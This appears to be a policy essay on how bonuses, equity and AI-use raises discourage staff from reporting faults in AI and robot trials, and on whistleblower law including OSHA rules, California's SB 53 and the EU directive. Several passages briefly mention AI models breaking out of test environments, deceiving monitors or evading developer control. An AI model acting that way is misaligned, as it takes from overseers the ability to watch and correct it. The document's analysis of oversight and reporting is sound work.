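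GAO found little research on whether the bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries. Of 26 studies of workplace safety, six examined incentive programmes, and only two of those looked at reporting. Neither found an effect. One was a survey of nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, so it measured impressions, and the other covered only behaviour-based rewards. Three of the other four incentive studies found fewer injuries, but they did not measure how much of the drop came from workers no longer reporting them.

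The case against the bonuses rested mainly on the opinions of experts and industry officials. Several told GAO that workers may hide a minor injury when the reward is large, and that this is more likely when one injury makes the whole team lose its reward. They also said proof is scarce because researchers cannot see workers' medical records, and so cannot identify those who were hurt but didn't report it.

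The review opens with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery paid bonuses for low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Both terms of the model could have kept people quiet there, but we can't tell from the disaster how much the bonuses contributed.

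#### Later surveys

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices at three union training programmes. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, 58 per cent had worked at jobs that rewarded people for avoiding injury or penalised them for being hurt. The researchers found no relationship between rewards and reporting, but reporting was 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined injured workers.

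In the model's terms, the apprentices' answers suggest that *rL* matters more than *R*, as one would expect if the rewards were small. GAO's example is a $100 bonus for a year without a reported injury. A worker who reported an injury would lose at most $100 of bonus, and a survey could easily miss so small an effect next to the fear of dismissal. The warehouse raise is 40 times as large, so these studies give little reason to think it wouldn't discourage reporting.

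Some workers say that incentives keep them from reporting injuries. The trade magazine ENR reports on a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters in which 27 per cent (about 36 people) admitted that they had at some point not reported an injury. Fear of losing a safety reward was among the reasons. But 72 per cent of those who had not reported an injury agreed that their injuries were too small to report, which would have been a reason even without a bonus.

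#### What a controlled study can measure

Few studies compare groups. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes one by Gregersen on drivers whose units shared a bonus. Each unit began the year with 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle, or 6,000 kronor for an average unit with 30 cars. Every accident its drivers caused reduced the sum by 100 or 200 kronor, depending on how serious it was. The unit spent whatever was left on a party or a trip. Sharing the bonus created peer pressure within each unit.

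That pressure could make a driver slow down, or it could make him repair a dented bumper at his own expense instead of reporting the accident. The number of reported accidents falls in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a second measure that drivers cannot influence, such as an inspection of every car at the end of the year. In an AI field test, a company could compare staff reports with the machine's logs. If the logs show 30 sudden movements and staff reported two, something is keeping staff from reporting the rest, although they may simply not have known that the movements mattered.

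The evidence gives good reason to expect some under-reporting when rewards are large, shared and easy to protect by saying nothing, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of how much. Concerns in an AI test are probably easier to hide than injuries, because an odd movement leaves no physical evidence, while a broken wrist needs a doctor. But reporting a concern usually doesn't end a trial, whereas a single injury can end an injury-free month.

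### What the American rule allows

In the US, 29 CFR *§ 1904.35 Employee involvement* (eCFR) requires employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting work-related injuries and illnesses. A procedure is unreasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. Employers also must not dismiss or discriminate against anyone for making such a report.

The text does not mention bonuses, and OSHA's view of them has changed. When it adopted the ban on retaliation in 2016, the agency named incentive programmes among the policies that could deter reports. OSHA (2016) explained that it was not prohibiting them across the board, but employers were left unsure which ones were safe. Two years later, Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, a memorandum from the agency's acting head of enforcement, replaced the earlier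 guidance with a more permissive reading:

- Employers may always reward workers for reporting near misses or hazards.
- They may also pay bonuses for low injury rates, and even withhold one because of a reported injury, if they have taken adequate precautions to make sure that employees feel free to report.
- A statement that nobody will suffer for reporting may not be enough, particularly when a report would cost workers a substantial reward.

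Stille suggests three precautions: rewards for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to measure how willing employees really are to report. Measuring willingness is the most useful and probably the hardest. The weekly practice stop would be one way to measure it in the warehouse.

The rule was still in force in August 2026. According to a summary of OSHA's July 2026 regulatory agenda by the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), none of its 30 proposals would change this section. The 2018 memorandum only interprets the rule, so a later administration could return to a stricter interpretation without rewriting the rule.

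The rule is of little direct help with most concerns in AI tests, because it covers reports of injuries and illnesses, and the three fast movements hurt nobody. Even if the arm injured a picker, the company could argue that it withheld the raises because the arm had failed, not because someone reported the injury. The memorandum is still a good guide for a company that wants to do more than the law requires. Its remark about substantial rewards applies to a $4,000 raise at least as well as to an injury bonus.

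### Raises for using AI

Some companies now pay staff directly for getting results from AI. In the Fortune article *Reward or threat?*, Lazzaro (2026) describes a scheme at Omnisend, a marketing software firm based in Lithuania. Employees can earn an extra raise each quarter if their use of AI has a measurable effect on the business. In the first quarter of 2026, just over half of the 246 employees received raises of 2 to 4 per cent.

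To qualify, an employee has to show a benefit in at least one of these areas:

- efficiency, meaning significant savings of time or money
- impact, such as better quality or business results
- adoption of the employee's workflow by teammates or other teams

Only the second criterion mentions quality, and no employee has to meet more than one. Each employee's manager decides whether they get a raise and how large it is. Rytis Lauris, the chief executive, admitted that the effect of AI is "honestly really difficult" to measure.

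In one case, the finance team set out to automate 36 per cent of one part of its invoice processing and automated up to 85 per cent. Everyone in the team who had worked on it got the raise. If one of them then noticed that the system sometimes paid the same invoice twice, reporting it would cast doubt on the saving that had just earned several colleagues more money. Lazzaro doesn't report any such problem at Omnisend, and the team may well have checked its work carefully. But a company with such a scheme needs to ask about errors separately, because the people who know the workflow best have a reason to think well of it.

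Omnisend's leaders also rely on comparison between colleagues. Lauris said that managers may tell a team which members got the raise and ask the others whether they would like to catch up. This gives employees more reason to use AI, and probably more reason to keep their doubts private. An employee who voices a serious worry about an AI tool could seem to be making excuses for not having earned the raise.

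The raises at Omnisend are smaller than the one in the warehouse example. On a $50,000 salary, they would come to $1,000 to $2,000 a year. They also come on top of the normal pay review, so an employee who gets none is no worse off. The scheme therefore puts less money at risk in any one quarter. But an employee can win or lose that money again three months later, whereas the warehouse trial ends after twelve weeks.

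### Equity at AI companies

Engineers at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares or similar rights. Equity rarely depends on a single test, but its value can depend on whether the next model comes out on time. An early employee's equity may be worth many times their annual salary.

Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in equity and has a concern about a model the company is testing on its own staff. The engineer thinks a report has a 10 per cent chance of delaying the release, and that a delay would reduce the equity's value by 2 per cent. The expected loss from reporting is 0.1 × 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $4,000. That is as much as the entire warehouse raise, though an engineer with $2 million can bear the loss more easily than a technician can.

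Equity can also be a reason to speak. If the fault has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out half the company's value, and a report would halve that chance, reporting saves the engineer an expected 0.005 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $5,000. After the $4,000 cost of reporting, the engineer gains $1,000. But if the engineer can sell the shares soon after the release, before any disaster, most of the $5,000 benefit disappears while the $4,000 cost remains, so reporting loses the engineer money. The incentive to report therefore depends on how long employees must hold their shares as well as how many they have.

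An engineer who owns shares has a financial reason to warn people only about harm that would reduce the company's value. That excludes damage a model does to other people's systems if investors don't react to it.

#### OpenAI's exit agreements

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* details a 2024 dispute at OpenAI that showed how a company could use equity as leverage over critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, announced in April that he had resigned. In May, he revealed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. By refusing, he had risked losing his vested equity, which he had already earned. It made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

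On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported on the news site Vox that departing employees who did not sign the agreement, or who later broke it, could lose their vested equity. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, which helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it. AIWI cites an estimate, from a post on the forum LessWrong, that more than 500 people may have signed.

The day after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In a memo to former employees, OpenAI said it never had. The company also promised to drop the clauses from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions on equity. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved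 them.

Under the clause, a former OpenAI employee risked losing money for criticising the company even if the criticism had no effect on its fortunes, whereas a technician whose raise depends on a trial's success loses money for reporting a fault only if the report makes the trial fail. The equity therefore belongs in *L* in the model. With $1.7 million at stake, someone who put the chance of enforcement at only 10 per cent faced an expected cost of $170,000. OpenAI had never cancelled any equity, but that made little difference to people who could not have known it.

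The agreements covered what departing employees said outside the company, so they did not directly stop an engineer from telling a manager about a fault. They could still affect a test. An employee who expects to leave within a year knows that a quarrel with the company might put their equity at risk, and journalists and regulators often turn to former employees when current staff won't talk.

Kokotajlo's refusal also shows that *V* can be very large. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. But a company cannot count on having such people, and should not design its reporting system around them.

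Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce existing ones. Other companies have disclosed less. According to AIWI, a January 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI were among the companies that received 0 because they had published no such protection.

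### An anonymous letter about Cruise

In May 2022, someone who claimed to work for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public". InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, quotes the writer as adding that "there is fear of admitting this because of expectations". The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* reports that the commission confirmed it had received the letter nearly two weeks before it allowed Cruise to charge passengers for driverless rides.

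The letter is therefore real, but its author's identity is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive, and neither could the technology site TechCrunch. One anonymous person's account also cannot show what employees "generally" believed. In the quoted passage, the writer blames expectations and does not mention bonuses or shares, so the passage is at most weak evidence that people at Cruise were afraid to speak, and no evidence that pay was the reason.

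Cruise responded by pointing to a favourable staff survey, but such surveys can miss serious concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm where employees completed a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantial concern. Even in the interviews, people softened what they said. The firm had nothing to do with self-driving cars, so the study doesn't show whether Cruise's staff were worried, but it does mean that a company should not treat high ratings as proof that nobody is worried.

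### When shared rewards help

Defenders of pay tied to success can point out that it gives people a reason to make the test succeed, which often means finding and fixing faults. A picker with a raise at stake may clean a dirty sensor without being asked. Omnisend turned to raises after games, videos and monthly "AI days" had increased activity but had little effect on the business. Its finance team then far exceeded its target, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the raises contributed.

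Research on safety bonuses offers some support. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* reviews earlier studies and reports that incentives generally improve safe behaviour. Most of the studies that compared rewards found that money worked best, though its effect declined over time.

In the model, the defenders are right when the expected gain from reporting a problem outweighs the risk of retaliation. Suppose the arm's gripper drops one box in twenty, and the company will judge the trial partly by broken goods. If nobody reports the fault, the trial has a 30 per cent chance of success. If someone reports it in week two, the vendor can repair it and the chance rises to 70 per cent. By reporting, the technician gains $4,000 × 0.4 = $1,600, and so does every picker. If the technician values colleagues' gains at five cents in the dollar, those gains add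 another $3,200. The total of $4,800 exceeds the $3,000 risk of retaliation, so the technician would report the fault even without caring about the boxes.

Pay that depends on success thus encourages people to report faults that would spoil the measured result anyway, but discourages them from reporting faults that the measurements would miss. The measurements would miss the three fast movements as long as nobody gets hurt. They would usually miss rare and severe dangers too, because a twelve-week trial will probably end before those dangers cause any harm.

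Staff with a raise at stake have the most reason to keep quiet just before the company decides. There is time to fix a problem reported in week two, but a report in week eleven may only delay the decision. If reports drop off in the last fortnight, the test lead can't assume that the arm has improved.

One response is to include safety in the definition of success, for example by setting a limit on near misses. This works only if the company can count near misses without relying on staff. If the count comes from workers' own reports, each report brings the site closer to the limit, so the scheme becomes another bonus for reporting few near misses. A target based on the arm's logs avoids this problem.

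### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the model to several ways of paying for the warehouse trial, with the pressure from colleagues included and *V* again assumed to be spread evenly between $0 and $10,000.

| Scheme | Technician's cost of speaking | Technicians who would speak |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 if the trial succeeds | $7,800 | 22 per cent |
| The same, plus $500 for any reasoned report | $7,300 | 27 per cent |
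| $4,000 if the arm still counts as a success a year later | $5,400 | 46 per cent |
| $3,000 for a sound test and $1,000 for success | $4,200 | 58 per cent |
| $4,000 for a sound test, whatever the result | $3,000 | 70 per cent |
| The same, plus $500 for any reasoned report | $2,500 | 75 per cent |

Paying for a sound test, whatever its result, is the most effective option because neither the technician nor their colleagues lose money when a concern is reported. A trial that keeps a company from buying 200 dangerous arms is worth the money, though sponsors may object that they would be paying for failure. This approach need not cost the company more. If honest reporting leaves a 50 per cent chance of success, a guaranteed payment of $2,000 costs the same on average as a $4,000 bonus paid only for success.

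A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as sound. If the sponsor decides after seeing the result, staff will suspect that "sound" means "successful", and the old incentive returns. The company should write down the criteria before the trial and let someone with no stake in the result apply them. Staff may also put less effort into making the arm work if they get the same payment either way. A small success payment would preserve some of their motivation, but fewer technicians would speak up. As the table shows, with $1,000 of the $4,000 tied to success, 58 per cent would speak instead of 70.

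**Rewards for reports** are easy to introduce, and OSHA always permits them for near misses and hazards. But a reward would have to be $4,800 to cancel the effect of the success payment, and with a reward that large, some people would invent faults or wait for a small one to grow. Removing the success payment is cheaper than offsetting it. The benefit of rewards may also fade. *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, based on interviews with nurses in Indonesia, cites a randomised experiment in which incentives improved people's motivation to report only in the short term. A modest reward is still worthwhile as a sign that the company wants to hear from people, provided the company also pays it for honest false alarms.

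Under **deferred pay**, the company waits to see how the arm performs after adoption before paying. A hidden fault has more time to emerge, so a worker who stays silent is less likely to be paid. In the table, the assumed chance of success after silence falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Deferral suits executives and engineers better than pickers, who may need the money sooner or leave before it is due. It also gives the company something to withhold, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. The conditions should therefore let the company cancel the payment only for concealing a fault, never for criticism.

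Keeping **safety staff outside the scheme** makes them more likely to pursue a technician's report, though the technician still has as much to lose by speaking up. Suppose the technician reports a fault 70 per cent of the time, and a safety officer with a raise at stake pursues such reports 70 per cent of the time. The concern gets through in 49 per cent of cases. If an officer on fixed pay pursues 95 per cent of reports, the figure rises to about 67 per cent. The FDA's advice to keep people with serious financial conflicts off monitoring boards has the same purpose. An officer whose friends are all waiting for raises will still feel some pressure, which is a reason to appoint one from another site.

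The test lead, who decides whether the arm keeps running, needs similar treatment. So does the sponsor, whose bonus may be much larger than any picker's. If a company pays its pickers for a sound test and its executives for a quick rollout, reports will reach people who have a financial reason not to want them. A company that has already promised a success payment can still repair much of the damage halfway through a trial by announcing in writing that everyone will get the money if a reported fault stops the arm.

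## Punishment for speaking up, and what the law protects

Paying the technician for a sound test removes the financial penalty for reporting a fault, but not the $3,000 expected cost of retaliation. Retaliation means harming a worker for raising a concern. It can be dismissal, but it can also be a demotion, a lost raise or worse shifts, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary management decisions.

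Laws against retaliation can reduce the harm workers face for speaking up, either by deterring employers from punishing them or by compensating them afterwards. These laws encourage workers to speak up only if workers know about them and believe they will work.

### What a worker has to show

CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, describes retaliation as an "adverse action" against an employee for a "protected activity". In practice, a worker usually has to show three things:

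1. **A protected report.** The law must cover the person, the subject and the recipient. A picker who mentions the robot arm only to a friend over dinner has probably not made one.
2. **A harmful act.** Dismissal clearly counts, but a manager's coldness may not.
3. **A link between the two.** The employer must have acted at least partly because of the report.

The link between raising a concern and being dismissed is often the hardest part to prove, because few employers write down that they are dismissing someone for speaking up. Courts therefore look at indirect evidence, such as how soon the dismissal followed, whether the employer changed its explanation, and how it treated people who behaved similarly but raised no concern.

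When an employer dismisses a worker soon after a warning, the timing is good evidence of retaliation but not proof. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 workers at different companies give their managers a serious warning. Over the next fortnight, employers dismiss 30 of them because of the warning and three for unrelated reasons. If we know only that a worker lost their job in that fortnight, there is a 30/33, or 91 per cent, chance that the warning was the reason. But people who give warnings may already be in conflict with their managers, so employers may dismiss more of them for unrelated reasons. If that number is 20 instead of three, the chance falls to 60 per cent.

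California deals with this uncertainty in two stages. The worker must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this second burden on the employer favours the worker, because the employer has most of the records.

### Why concerns about AI fit badly

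Most of these laws protect a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be wrong, so the technician does not have to prove that the arm is faulty. The subject of the report is a bigger obstacle, because American laws for private companies mostly protect reports that someone has broken the law or that staff are in danger at work. A report of the arm's three fast movements fits the second category. An engineer's worry that an unreleased model hides its reasoning may fit neither, because no law forbids a company from training such a model and the people in danger may not be staff.

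Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use OpenAI's July incident as an example. They imagine an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government body beforehand. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. State laws usually focus on illegal conduct, though Sayidali, Ganz and Koch cite New York's as an exception.

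A worker's wording can therefore matter. "The arm crossed the yellow line while a picker was in reach, and I think the guarding is inadequate" describes a danger to staff and possibly a breach of safety rules. "I don't trust this arm" could come from the same observation but would be much harder to defend in court. It is unfair to expect a picker to know this, so a reporting form should ask who could get hurt and whether any safety rule may apply.

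### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. On 21 November 2025 he sued the company in federal court, claiming it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Many of the alleged dangers affected Figure's own staff. The technology commentator Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises these claims from the complaint:

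- A malfunctioning robot hit a steel refrigerator and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep, narrowly missing an employee.
- A robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.
- In impact tests, the F.02 robot exerted more than 20 times the force of the human pain threshold, and enough to fracture a skull.
- Employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

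The complaint also alleges that Figure removed a safety feature for appearance without the safety team's approval, and that it had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an article by the French law firm DDG. Without records, someone investigating the near-kick might never learn about the refrigerator incident.

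Gruendel's suit rests on three grounds in California law:

| Ground | What it protects | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Reports of what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law | He must connect the dangers to a legal rule |
| Labor Code section 98.6 | Internal complaints about working conditions, with a presumption of retaliation if dismissal follows within 90 days | Figure can rebut the presumption |
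| Wrongful termination in violation of public policy | Employees who try to uphold important public interests, such as workplace safety | He must show that this was why he lost his job |

His warnings about staff fit these grounds better than his warnings about future customers. Figure planned to put its robots in homes, but its new household model was not yet on sale, so the danger to families was still in the future.

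The timing helps Gruendel's case. According to Kalil's summary, he had recently received a raise, and a review on 29 July 2025 praised his "continued growth and impact". Figure dismissed him on 2 September, citing a change in business direction. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired after warning* that, after he sued, a spokesperson said the reason was "poor performance" and promised to refute his allegations in court. Courts are often suspicious when an employer changes its explanation.

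But Figure could reply that both reasons were true, or that it had given a departing employee the kinder one. A good review in July does not show how he worked in August. Figure might also cite a June LinkedIn post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but that post was about batteries, so it is weak evidence that the robots were safe to stand beside.

Gruendel also alleges that executives showed investors a safety plan and then "gutted" it the same month they closed a funding round valuing Figure at $39 billion. That would give the company a motive to silence him, but he has to prove this claim too. The public accounts come mainly from his complaint and do not establish how dangerous the robots were, whether Figure broke any law, or why it dismissed him. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the complaint.

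### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. A week later, the three published a letter, and each gave a short account online. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) report what they said.

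| Person | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in its audit of the July incident | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she received it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do |
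| Mikita Balesni | The company's investigation of the July incident, and work with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor | Believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests |

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what information the three had mishandled or link the dismissals to METR.

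The three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They also say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang's account does not make clear whether she used the email access after she no longer needed it. If she had read an executive's private messages without permission, OpenAI would have had a reason to discipline her, whatever her views on safety. If she only still had access because of an oversight by the IT department, that would be a weak reason to dismiss her.

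The biggest difference from the Figure case is that Gruendel points to written warnings just before his dismissal, while press accounts of the OpenAI case do not identify a particular warning that any of the three gave managers before losing their jobs. Their letter set out concerns about monitoring and outside audits, but it came after they had lost their jobs. A court would need to know what each had reported, to whom and when.

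METR is a private organisation, not an authority, and California's laws do not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. Korbak might therefore have no claim even if OpenAI dismissed him purely for talking to METR. Warnings to a manager could be protected, but only if their subject also qualified.

None of the three had announced a lawsuit by mid-October. The public record doesn't establish that they broke the rules or that OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. The company's reason could also be sound for one of them and not for another. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people outside the safety team for handling information in the same way.

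The letter warns that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" are making other employees afraid to speak. Dismissals can have this effect even if OpenAI was right to make them. In the earlier model, 70 per cent of technicians paid for a sound test would report a fault. If an unexplained dismissal raises their perceived chance of losing the job from 5 to 15 per cent, the cost of speaking triples to $9,000 and only 10 per cent would report it. Explaining the dismissals clearly could have limited the damage.

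Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about its chatbot Grok. Such cases cannot show how common retaliation is, because some people who lose their jobs for other reasons may blame their warnings, and people too frightened to warn anyone never appear in the news.

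### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from a working group convened by California's governor, recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, put part of that advice into law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

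The law's new protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text of the statute at FindLaw, they may report either of two things if they have reasonable cause to believe it:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
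- The developer has broken the law's transparency rules, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident.

Covered employees may report a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to raise it with the company first. The law does not explicitly protect them if they tell the public, even in an emergency.

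#### A high threshold

A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

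*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, criticises this threshold because nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new kind of AI failure. A model that might kill 50 people would not meet it, whereas New York's law can cover a danger to a single person.

An employee at a large developer may also be protected by California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with power to act. SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to ignore their own published safety frameworks. An engineer worried about missing monitoring would therefore be on firmer ground if the company's framework had promised that monitoring, because the engineer could report the broken promise without having to predict a catastrophe. This gives companies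 a reason to keep their promises vague, as many frameworks already are.

#### The internal channel

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. These rules would make it harder for one manager to hide a concern, although monthly updates are too slow for an urgent one.

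Employees who report anonymously may still be identified. If only a dozen people work on a certain risk, an executive can often guess who wrote the report, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid trying to find out. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause". Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new law.

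The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Lawsuits are probably a greater deterrent, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other covered employees.

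### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether they report it inside or outside the company. It would not set a threshold like California's 50 casualties. The bill would also stop employers from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration, and AIWI notes that it offers double back pay.

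In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Their version adds contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

Congress has since received stronger bills on AI itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the draft SAFE AI Act because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Employees could then talk to a public official on site, but they would still need a law that stopped the company from dismissing them for it.

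Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, argue that "substantial and specific" danger is a familiar standard from the law for government employees. The bill requires a reasonable belief, so an employee could not rely on a fear with no evidence behind it. That requirement helps answer an objection companies might raise, that the standard is too vague for AI because serious people disagree about what is dangerous. Protecting employees only once experts agree would leave out many of the people who notice a danger first.

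### The EU whistleblower directive

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people. Besides employees, it protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and people who help someone report. It also protects relatives who could face retaliation at work. LawAI contrasts this with SB 53 because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The directive mainly protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety and data protection. It also covers reports of breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of the Act itself. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting that a company was testing high-risk software on staff without the consent the Act requires.

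But many of the Act's duties do not apply yet, and a model that only its developer uses may behave dangerously without breaching the Act. The directive generally does not cover reports of a danger that involves no breach, although individual EU countries may protect more kinds of reports.

Companies with at least 50 workers must normally have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to give feedback. If a picker reported the arm in the first week of the twelve-week trial, the feedback could lawfully arrive after the trial ended. But the picker may go straight to a public authority instead. Workers who tell the public are protected if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

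The directive also helps workers prove retaliation, the hardest part of their case. Once they show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

### Who is left out

Suppose three people raise concerns: a picker who works beside the arm, a contractor who attacks AI models to find their faults, and a researcher employed by a large AI developer.

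| Law and subject of the report | Picker | Contractor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic danger, even if legal | No | No | Only as a covered employee |
| California's general law: suspected illegality | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| US workplace safety law: danger to staff | Yes | Usually no | Yes, but it rarely fits concerns about models |
| Amendment to the defence bill, not yet law: substantial and specific danger | Doubtful, as it is written for people at AI companies | Yes | Yes |
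| EU directive: breach of listed EU laws | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not for a danger that breaks no rule |

The picker has more protection than the table's first row suggests, because workplace safety laws predate AI and apply regardless of how a machine works. In the EU, the robot arm may breach product safety rules, and the 1989 framework directive separately protects workers who ask their employer to remove a hazard. In the United States, a worker who relies on the federal safety law has only 30 days to complain to OSHA about retaliation and cannot sue personally under that law. A picker who takes two months to realise that the worse shifts are a punishment would miss that deadline.

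The picker's welfare concerns have less protection, because there may be no safety rule against the arm's exhausting pace. But US labour law generally protects employees who act together over working conditions, even without a union. Two pickers who complain about the pace on behalf of their team are therefore safer than one who complains alone. This protection excludes supervisors, so a test lead who joins them may risk more than they do.

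The contractor has the least protection in California, although the job is to look for dangers. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer can decline to renew the contract, which looks like an ordinary business decision. Someone who works full time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. LawAI also points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms, so a company could drop an outside assessor for an unwelcome finding.

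Whether SB 53 protects the researcher depends largely on the job description. A member of the team that handles loss of control is probably covered. An engineer who prepares training data and notices that a model is deceiving its monitors may not be, despite having the same evidence. That engineer could pass the evidence to a covered colleague, but would then have to trust someone else to report it. A broader rule would protect anyone who works on or with the model, because a company cannot predict who will notice a fault.

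### Confidentiality and the right to warn

Employers' strongest argument is that AI companies have secrets worth keeping. A stolen model or a description of how to evade monitoring could help criminals. Companies also need to share such information with many employees, and they will share less if any employee is free to publish it. Fewer people would then be able to notice a problem.

The risk that someone wrongly publishes sensitive details grows with the number of people who can decide alone to do so. Suppose 200 employees know about a security hole, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear the details. The chance that at least one publishes them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each first had to convince an independent reviewer who wrongly agreed one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. This reduction is a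 good reason to require review before publication, but not to forbid employees from approaching the reviewer.

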